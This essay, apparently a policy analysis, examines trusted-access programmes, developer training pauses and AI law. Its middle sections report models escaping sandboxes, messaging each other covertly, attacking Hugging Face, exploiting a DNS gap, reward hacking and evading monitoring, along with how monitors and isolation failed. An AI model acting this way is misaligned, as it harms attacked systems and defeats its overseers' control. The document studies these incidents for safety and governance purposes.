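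An attacker who wins approval or steals an approved account can use everything the programme unlocks until somebody notices, whereas getting one request past a classifier yields only one answer. So developers still have reason to monitor approved users and to keep some requests off limits even to them.

### What the programmes unlock

Anthropic and OpenAI run several programmes of this kind:

| Programme | Who can get access | What it unlocks | What stays restricted |
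|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Partner organisations that Anthropic selects | Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards | The model itself, for everyone else |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security professionals who apply | Dual-use work such as authorised break-in tests | Prohibited work such as ransomware |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Researchers who apply | Biology that classifiers would otherwise block | Work on biological weapons |
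| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | People who verify their identity, and teams whose employers apply | Fewer refusals of defensive work | Malware, data theft and unauthorised testing |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features (OpenAI) | A small group of testers, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders | Advanced cybersecurity work | The same work, for everyone else |

Project Glasswing relies most on trust in the user. Anthropic started it in April 2026 with an earlier Mythos model, for organisations that build or maintain widely used software. No cyber classifier checks partners' requests to Mythos 5, so safety depends on how each partner runs the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company was still developing rules for these partners on 31 August, nearly 12 weeks after the model's release.

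The two verification programmes are for people who need only part of what the classifiers block. Anthropic can give approved testers more help without having to decide that everything they ask for is harmless.

OpenAI's trusted access programme grew out of a rapid rise in its models' hacking skills. Their scores on capture-the-flag challenges (practice hacking exercises) rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The company was by then preparing the programme, which it announced in February 2026.

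OpenAI chose a more selective arrangement for Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in its safety framework. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one set of tests, Astra found and used two unknown flaws while exploiting known ones. OpenAI measured these skills with Daybreak Blue access, so users with that access can expect much more cyber capability than the ordinary version provides.

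OpenAI also places tighter restrictions on accounts it assesses as higher risk. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from these accounts, and the monitoring system examines more of each account's activity together. This approach requires evidence against particular users, but everyone else can use the model without applying for access. It does little against an attacker with a new account and no suspicious history.

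Ordinary users also bear some of the burden. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might stop long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when a program calls the model through the API, the task stops.

### Who loses when access needs approval

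Approval takes time, which is a particular problem in security because a company that discovers a break-in can't wait for approval. An approved account would have helped Hugging Face's staff with their investigation in July only if they had arranged it beforehand.

Some defenders may never qualify for access. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may have no employer to vouch for them, while a large software company can easily show who it is and what it protects. An order like the June directive can also cut off foreign defenders even after a developer has approved them.

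Monitoring approved users also has a drawback. A security firm may have promised its clients that nobody else will hold details of their unrepaired flaws. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, the firm has to break that promise, renegotiate it or do without the model.

The best argument for selective access is that a small group of defenders can protect many people. If a partner repairs a flaw in a common web browser, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people the developer would never have approved for access. Giving partners a head start could prevent many attacks if they fix the flaws before attackers get a comparable model. The benefit is much smaller for software that only one hospital or town council uses, because no selected partner is likely to examine it.

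In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI opposed both unrestricted release and confining the best cyber capabilities to a few chosen organisations. This was partly because criminals can do real harm without the most advanced models, and because many of their targets run old software and install updates irregularly. Those organisations need help, but many seem unlikely to be chosen as early testers.

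Astra's initial release is hard to reconcile with that argument, except as a temporary measure. The case for the restriction weakens as other developers catch up. *Path to Astra* says access will expand to more defenders, but not how many or when. It also gives no rejection rate or waiting time, so outsiders can't estimate how many defenders the restriction affects.

OpenAI has conceded that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work. Approving users reduces this conflict more than a better text classifier could, because it adds information that the text doesn't contain. I therefore expect it to work best for professions with licences, employers and contracts to check, and worst for students and volunteers.

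### When the danger comes from the model

Approving a user gives a developer evidence about the user but not about the model. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real computer systems during security tests, although the people running the tests did not want to attack anyone. The companies restricted activities in response, and had to decide how much work to stop when they did not yet fully understand why the models had misbehaved.

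Much of that work was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Each task comes with an environment, meaning the tools, files and scoring rules that the model works with. The three main pauses differed considerably in scope:

| | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, after the July incident | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
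| Stopped | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk RL environments for several weeks | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet, and RL on the latest models meant for release for two weeks | The affected run permanently, then other training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models |
| Continued | Other RL, public models and partners' use of Mythos 5 | Smaller-scale training and some research under new controls | Work with less capable models |
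| Needed before work resumed | Real-time blocking, better isolation and new rules for outside evaluators | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and, for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | A confirmed repair and further attempts to break the defences |

### Anthropic stops the riskiest environments

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Its models had been running without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability, and they could reach the internet because an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests, which deliberately gave the model internet access.

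Anthropic understood that security had failed because it relied on the configuration of the test environment as the only real barrier, but it was much less sure why the models kept going. It suggests that the models, having been told that the exercise was a simulation, explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic restarted the evaluations while it was still using interpretability and repeated runs in altered environments to find out how much the models had realised.

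That was defensible because the new barriers didn't depend on the answer. A classifier now blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators must test the isolation before they start and state the limits of the exercise in every prompt. Anthropic also had some evidence for keeping the pause narrow. When it searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations, it found misconfigurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox or compromising an outside system.

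The pause on RL environments relied on a more speculative idea about the cause. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had taught its models to cheat, a problem known as reward hacking. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model attacked other systems and tried to evade monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much better.

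The experiment shows that enough bad environments can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they produced the July incidents. Anthropic claims only that they may have contributed. Pausing the higher-risk environments while continuing the rest was therefore a narrow restriction based on a plausible but unconfirmed theory.

Anthropic had already tried other narrow measures. In February, it discarded three days of training on a Mythos model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. But these efforts focused on training and Anthropic's own systems, and the company admits they missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

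The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, during this campaign. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar points out that it went undetected for about three months, until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The incident arose outside the areas where Anthropic had expected problems and improved security.

### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's July incident began with research models that the company never intended to release. During training in May and June, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages through a software service that OpenAI hosted. Agents later broke through that service to reach the internet, and then attacked Hugging Face.

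Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access a month earlier. When warning signs appeared in the later evaluation, the on-call staff decided not to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Stopping that one evaluation, a very narrow restriction, might have been enough if the staff had recognised the danger.

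After the incident, OpenAI imposed much broader restrictions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let some resume under new controls. Anthropic followed the same sequence with its biology filter.

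On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for release. The model behind the incident wasn't one of these, so the pause wasn't limited to the kind of model that had misbehaved. OpenAI was concerned about both the incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The scope of the pause depended more on what the models could do and what their environments allowed than on any finding about why one model had attacked Hugging Face.

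OpenAI paused the largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It did smaller runs first to test its safeguards and collect more evidence about the models' behaviour. It also extended monitoring to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Continuing work under close supervision is less disruptive than stopping completely, but it requires extra computing power for as long as the monitoring lasts.

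### The wider pause in September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions. Its task was to search a stored copy of the web. When the searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS (the system that translates website names into addresses) and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

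OpenAI stopped more work than it had in July, even though it knew the immediate cause in detail and less harm seems to have followed. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company had assumed in its safety case (its structured argument that the work was safe) that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The incident exposed a gap in the network controls, and other runs might have relied on the same controls.

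The monitoring worked only partly. It raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a reviewer began looking at it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. If that rule applied to this alert, the run continued for about five times as long as it should have.

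OpenAI then found similar cases. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says that the monitoring hadn't rated all of them as severely as expected. In some, reviewers had concluded that an agent hadn't got out because it failed to get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached outside services. If OpenAI had stopped only the run it knew about, any other runs using the same route could have continued.

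OpenAI decided not to resume training the affected model. Training had correctly penalised this behaviour but evidently hadn't prevented it, so OpenAI planned to start a new run with additional alignment measures.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the pause to agents going beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer, which OpenAI disclosed hours before announcing the pause. In its own report, OpenAI attributes the pause to the September network failure. Both may have affected the decision, but the network failure explains its scope much better.

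### Whether scope followed knowledge

The two companies did not always pause less work when they better understood the cause of an incident. OpenAI imposed its broadest pause after the incident whose immediate cause it understood best, while Anthropic continued most training even though important questions about its models' motives were unanswered.

A developer also needs to know what else depends on the safeguard that failed. Anthropic could inspect environments one at a time for an open internet connection, which made a narrow pause workable. OpenAI had found a fault in controls that many runs might share, so it could know exactly how one agent had escaped and still not know which other runs were safe.

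OpenAI's first pause didn't prevent the September incident, but a broader one might not have either. The company had already strengthened its network controls and had people try to break them, but it missed the DNS gap. Stopping twice as much work would have left that gap in place unless the extra time or staff had led someone to find it. Whatever the right scope of the pause, the search for weaknesses was probably too shallow.

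OpenAI also chose the scope of that pause without knowing about some earlier incidents. Mediafax reports that an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June, and that OpenAI didn't discover this until 11 August. A developer that learns of its failures months late may think a problem is confined to one activity because it hasn't yet looked at the others.

The same delay makes it hard to judge whether Anthropic's narrower pause was sufficient. An earlier breach went unnoticed for three months, so a few weeks without a detected breach after a restart are weak evidence. Anthropic has since said that its testing before release did not indicate misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the behaviour, including an impossible hacking exercise in a misconfigured environment, but still describes the problem as unsettled science.

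Nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice. If OpenAI had repaired the DNS gap and stopped only one run, the other runs might have caused no trouble. If Anthropic had stopped all RL, it might have prevented an incident that nobody has discovered, or just lost several weeks. Comparing pauses doesn't solve this, because the models, tasks and monitoring changed between them. The companies also wrote most of the accounts themselves, and people rarely report a decision to keep working when it caused no visible harm.

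A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful competitors, a drawback that doesn't appear in these cases. This objection is stronger against a pause of many months than against one of two weeks. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

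### After the restart in October

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, which would have begun on the day of the incident. But OpenAI first stopped the affected run and decided on the wider pause later, so the wider pause was probably shorter than 11 days.

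OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it resumed work. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

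These results are the best available evidence for the wider pause because they show that a repair limited to DNS would have left other ways out. They don't show that an ordinary training run would have found those routes, since OpenAI had told these agents to escape. OpenAI could perhaps have run the same tests without stopping so much other work, but training would then have continued behind defences it had reason to doubt.

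Training resumed with a ban on live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes building an offline world for its models and several layers of isolation around it. OpenAI replaced a temporary stop to nearly everything with a lasting limit on one activity. The September agent was also supposed to be offline, so the protection depends on how well OpenAI enforces the ban.

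METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither had verified the fixes.

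## Law: rules that must cover models nobody can sort in advance

OpenAI could choose the scope of each pause after seeing what went wrong. Legislators usually have to decide what to restrict before the models exist, and they know much less about those models than the developers do. They therefore tend to base AI laws on something an official can check, such as the amount of computing used in training, the size of the developer or the purpose of a system, hoping that it correlates with danger.

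### Deciding before or after the event

A law on water pollution can list the substances that nobody may release, or it can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave the courts to decide later which substances count. Lawyers call the list a rule and the open wording a standard. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) gave an early economic account of how the choice affects costs and behaviour, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) explains it with this example. A rule usually costs more to write, because somebody must study the substances in advance. A standard costs more to follow and enforce, because each factory must guess what a court will decide, and the court must study the substances whenever a case comes up.

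A rule is over-inclusive if it covers harmless cases, which lowers its precision, and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones, which lowers its coverage. A list of banned substances will probably include a few that turn out to be safe, and it can't include any that haven't been invented yet. A rule can also err by treating different cases alike. If a law sets one penalty for all pollutants, based on their average harm, the penalty is too harsh for the mild ones and too lenient for the worst. An AI law that places the same duties on every model above a certain size has this problem if those models differ widely in danger.

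A standard in theory lets a court consider everything relevant to a case, but Kaplow thinks this overrates courts, which have limited time. He observes that many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would come up with. Still, there is some reason to prefer standards for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems). A detailed rule is most worth writing when it will apply to many actions, and only five to ten American companies build these systems, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

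A court applying a standard may rule too late to prevent the harm. If it finds after a catastrophe that a developer should not have published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable where harm is fast or irreversible, but they warn that it requires lawmakers to predict the harm and so risks covering too much. A preventive rule must also depend on facts the regulated company can find out. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 failed in this respect because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals.

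### Training compute

Several laws and bills on frontier AI set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and protect it against cyberattack, among other duties. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold, so the Act combines a fixed rule with a more flexible standard for unusual cases.

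California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

Curl and Rozenshtein point out that compute is easy to measure and that outsiders can detect the huge data centres that the largest training runs require. An official can apply a compute threshold before training starts, without knowing what the model will be able to do.

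Little evidence supports the thresholds. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no research had found models above that threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of the bill defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

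A fixed training-compute threshold soon covers much more than the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, counted over 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale, roughly where the EU set its threshold, by June 2025, only two years after GPT-4 came out. Whether this makes the EU's rule over-inclusive depends on its purpose. If models of that scale are dangerous, their growing number doesn't make them safer. If the aim is to concentrate a few experts' attention on the most advanced systems, the threshold has to rise as computing gets cheaper.

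Under-inclusion is harder to fix. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. A compute threshold between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047. Such models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main phase of training and from extra computation while answering. That later training used to take about 1% of a model's training compute, but by 2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20%.

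Lawmakers also have to decide whether a model's training total includes computing used to generate artificial training data, repeat part of a failed run, or test a technique that didn't work. If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, they must decide whether the successor is covered even when its own training falls below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that all these questions can be answered. But two states could answer them differently, and developers could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

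A law could avoid proxies by naming the danger directly, such as by covering any model that can help design a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not testing their models. A company that tested for the ability might take on new duties, while one that never tested could carry on as before. Since the public depends heavily on developers' own tests, such a law might leave everyone knowing less about where the risks are.

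### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place the duties on companies. For example, the duties could apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. OpenAI would then have the same duties whether it trained a large model or a small one, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as new. The company could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found and the precautions it had taken.

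Some writers compare frontier AI to banking, where American law often regulates institutions according to their size. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug maker's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory. A failure inside a bank, however, can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. An AI developer can likewise make a model more dangerous by neglecting to monitor it. Some of the developer's worst mistakes, such as letting a foreign government steal an algorithm or failing to notice a saboteur on the staff, might have nothing to do with a model's properties.

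Models that seem acceptable one at a time can also be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that has a very capable agent with no special knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model with that knowledge. A law based on assessing each model separately might allow both.

The incidents of 2026 support the case for regulating companies. A law that applied to models only once they were released would not have covered the research models that attacked Hugging Face, and a compute threshold doesn't measure a company's network security or how its staff respond to warnings.

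One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the trigger. Courts already disregard similar divisions in bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and there are so few companies at the frontier that the split would be fairly easy to spot. A much more serious objection is that a small firm could build a dangerous system. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer.

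A small firm can modify an existing model instead of building one from scratch. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers people who modify somebody else's model, from individuals to large corporations. They can make a model more capable or remove its safeguards, sometimes by accident. Thousands of Hugging Face repositories are associated with removing safeguards, and few of the people behind them are likely to come near any spending threshold.

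Covering all these people directly would make the law extremely broad, and many of them don't know enough about the underlying model to assess its risks. The original developer knows more but can't predict every modification. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and a legal requirement that original developers limit the risks from modification. They would add legal duties only for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems sensible for models that a company hosts itself, but the original developer of an open-weight model can do very little after release.

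If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, reports from the largest developers would give governments several months' warning of what many smaller groups will soon be able to do, but wouldn't stop those groups from doing it.

### Regulating the use

Use-based laws restrict what people do with a model rather than the model itself. They work well when the use is enough to identify the harm. Nearly every US state has banned non-consensual intimate deepfakes, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove them when notified. A size threshold for models would do little to prevent these images. In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NTIA notes that people make them with models well below 10 billion parameters, its threshold for a dual-use foundation model.

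General-purpose models are much harder to regulate by use, because people use them for almost everything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill against algorithmic discrimination that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a business might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or to have a language model help draft the job description.

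The bill targeted a real problem, and an impact assessment may be reasonable for a system that decides on loans. But the bill's wording would have covered an enormous number of harmless uses, and it would have required ordinary businesses to answer technical questions about AI systems that even experts might struggle with.

Laws of this kind can still miss the frontier AI risks that worry people most. A model may learn to deceive its developer during training, before it has any customers, and a user has little chance of detecting this later. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating users makes little sense if an AI system might blackmail them. Legislators would also have to predict how people will use abilities that don't exist yet.

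Rules that respond to actual uses are better targeted, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that they also let a regulator learn from the harm and adjust. That is a good argument for harms that people can recognise and repair, such as an unfair refusal of a loan, but a poor one for an epidemic.

### Wide scope and light duties

A law's breadth depends on both what it requires and whom it covers. Suppose 30 models exceed a compute threshold, and one unidentified model among them will cause harm of 300 if it stays in use. Banning a model loses legitimate use worth 15, while requiring that it be tested and the results reported costs 0.5. The reports would narrow the search to five models, with an 80% chance that the dangerous one is among them.

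| Policy | Cost of bans and reports | Remaining expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Ban all 30 models | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Ban five models at random | 75 | 250 | 325 |
| Require reports on all 30, then ban the five suspects | 90 | 60 | 150 |

Reporting costs only 15 in total and makes a narrow ban worthwhile. The reporting duty would still be worthwhile at any cost below 5.5 per model, which is more than a third of the cost of a ban. Its precision is low, since 29 of the 30 models are harmless, but that matters little when the burden is light. A broad reporting duty can therefore be worthwhile even if a broad ban on the same models is not.

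California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and would have let the attorney general seek damages from those that didn't. The state's later bill, SB 53, kept the same compute threshold but relies mainly on disclosure.

Kaplow's analysis gives another reason to ask developers for reports. Self-reporting tends to be efficient when the people concerned can get information much more cheaply than the government can, as AI companies clearly can. He adds that more detailed reporting requirements can make people spend money working out how best to report, without changing what they do.

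The example works only if the reports are informative. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and some of the break-ins of 2026 went unnoticed for months. A company might also describe its results as favourably as it dares. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime finding that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. Competent inspectors may therefore improve a reporting law more than heavy fines would.

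### Open-weight models

In its 2024 report on open-weight models, NTIA considered three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring, without any immediate restriction.

NTIA thought restrictions could keep dangerous tools from terrorists and hostile states, but could also slow safety research, drive talent abroad and achieve little if other countries kept publishing comparable models. It expected targeted restrictions to have smaller drawbacks than broad ones, and it valued monitoring partly because the government could use the results to target later measures. It acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive for the government and burden small companies, and that it might expose commercial secrets.

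This decision seems to conflict with the earlier argument that irreversible release is a reason to restrict first and learn later. NTIA's approach makes sense if the models already published were not very dangerous and studying them would reveal when a later one might be. The government would also have to recognize the danger before that model was published, because evidence that arrives after publication can help only with later models. NTIA also described staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually as it learns about the risks. That would have preserved more options, but researchers would have waited longer for full access.

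Since then, federal policy has continued to favor open models but dropped part of the monitoring. A 2023 executive order required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and capacity, so that the government could see where advanced training might happen. The new administration rescinded the order in January 2025, and its AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. The Commerce Department still tests some models, as it did with Fable 5's safeguards. States have taken over some of the information-gathering. They enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025, but only a few, such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, concern catastrophic risk.

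### Restrictions that affect speech

In the United States, a government that restricts an AI system may also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and to treat a model's answers as the speech of the person using it. They think a model's weights are probably unprotected, because weights instruct a machine and don't communicate ideas between people. Some commenters on NTIA's report disagreed about weights, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

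If the First Amendment applies, a law that restricts particular topics must pass strict scrutiny. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it, so the law may be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. The Supreme Court has said that the law need not be "perfectly tailored", but courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their broad scope could deter parody and satire.

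Anthropic was free to block nearly all questions about biology in Fable 5 because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. If Congress had ordered every AI company to do the same, the law would have been hard to defend in court, since even Anthropic agreed that most of the blocked questions were harmless. After August, challengers could also have cited Anthropic's narrower filter as proof that a less restrictive option existed. A court might also find the law under-inclusive if people could get the same answers from open-weight models that it didn't cover.

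To tailor a law narrowly, lawmakers therefore need to know what to target, and they usually don't. Mark and Scher suggest using the risk categories in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies. They also note that the government doesn't have to prove that an attack is imminent. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, because any support could free resources for violence. Mark and Scher expect courts to see a similar danger in models that help people make biological weapons, but to be more sceptical about a loss of control over AI.

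A rule that ignores subject matter faces an easier test. It must serve an important interest, but it needn't be the least restrictive way to do so. This could, strangely, make a broad compute limit easier to defend than a narrow ban on answers about a few pathogens, although the ban would affect far fewer people.

A restriction's legality also depends on its form. Courts can accept a licensing system that has clear criteria, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to a judge, and that requires the government to justify each refusal. Mark and Scher think an outright moratorium would come much closer to a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts allow prior restraints only to prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a federal court stopped a magazine from printing a supposed recipe for a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a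 newspaper published the information.

### The case for a general halt

Some people argue that the same ignorance justifies a far broader restriction than any of these laws. Mark and Scher observe that governments have usually regulated new dangers after a disaster. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. They fear that society could not recover from losing control of a system more intelligent than people. If they are right, a government would have to act before it had seen the danger, for example by refusing to let training begin until a developer had made a case that it would be safe.

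Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports an international halt to frontier AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the institute, suggest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should be able to hold more than eight of 2024's most advanced AI chips without international monitoring. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power would be enough to be fatal.

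The decision theory discussed earlier supports such a broad limit if the premises are right. Critics can dispute how likely the catastrophe is, or object again that a halt might itself cause disasters. The case for a halt is therefore much stronger for someone who thinks continuing would probably cause extinction than for someone who thinks extinction is one remote possibility among several.

A halt would also have to be close to universal, unlike companies' self-imposed pauses. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that strict limits on possessing powerful models would work for long without intensive international cooperation, and worry about the effect on personal liberty. Chips are easier to control than software. Curl and Rozenshtein report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML supplies all the machines that leading factories use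 for the most demanding step. They also warn that chip controls encourage people to find ways to do more with less computing.

Advocates of a halt can answer that governments should also restrict the research behind such improvements. Mark and Scher examine a system for classifying AI research as secret, modelled on American law about nuclear weapons. But they expect this proposal to face the hardest constitutional test, because it would stop scientists from publishing. The government would need hard evidence of immediate and irreparable damage, and they wrote in 2025 that no such evidence yet existed for AI. The government has more evidence to present in court since the break-ins of 2026, although these were far less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb.
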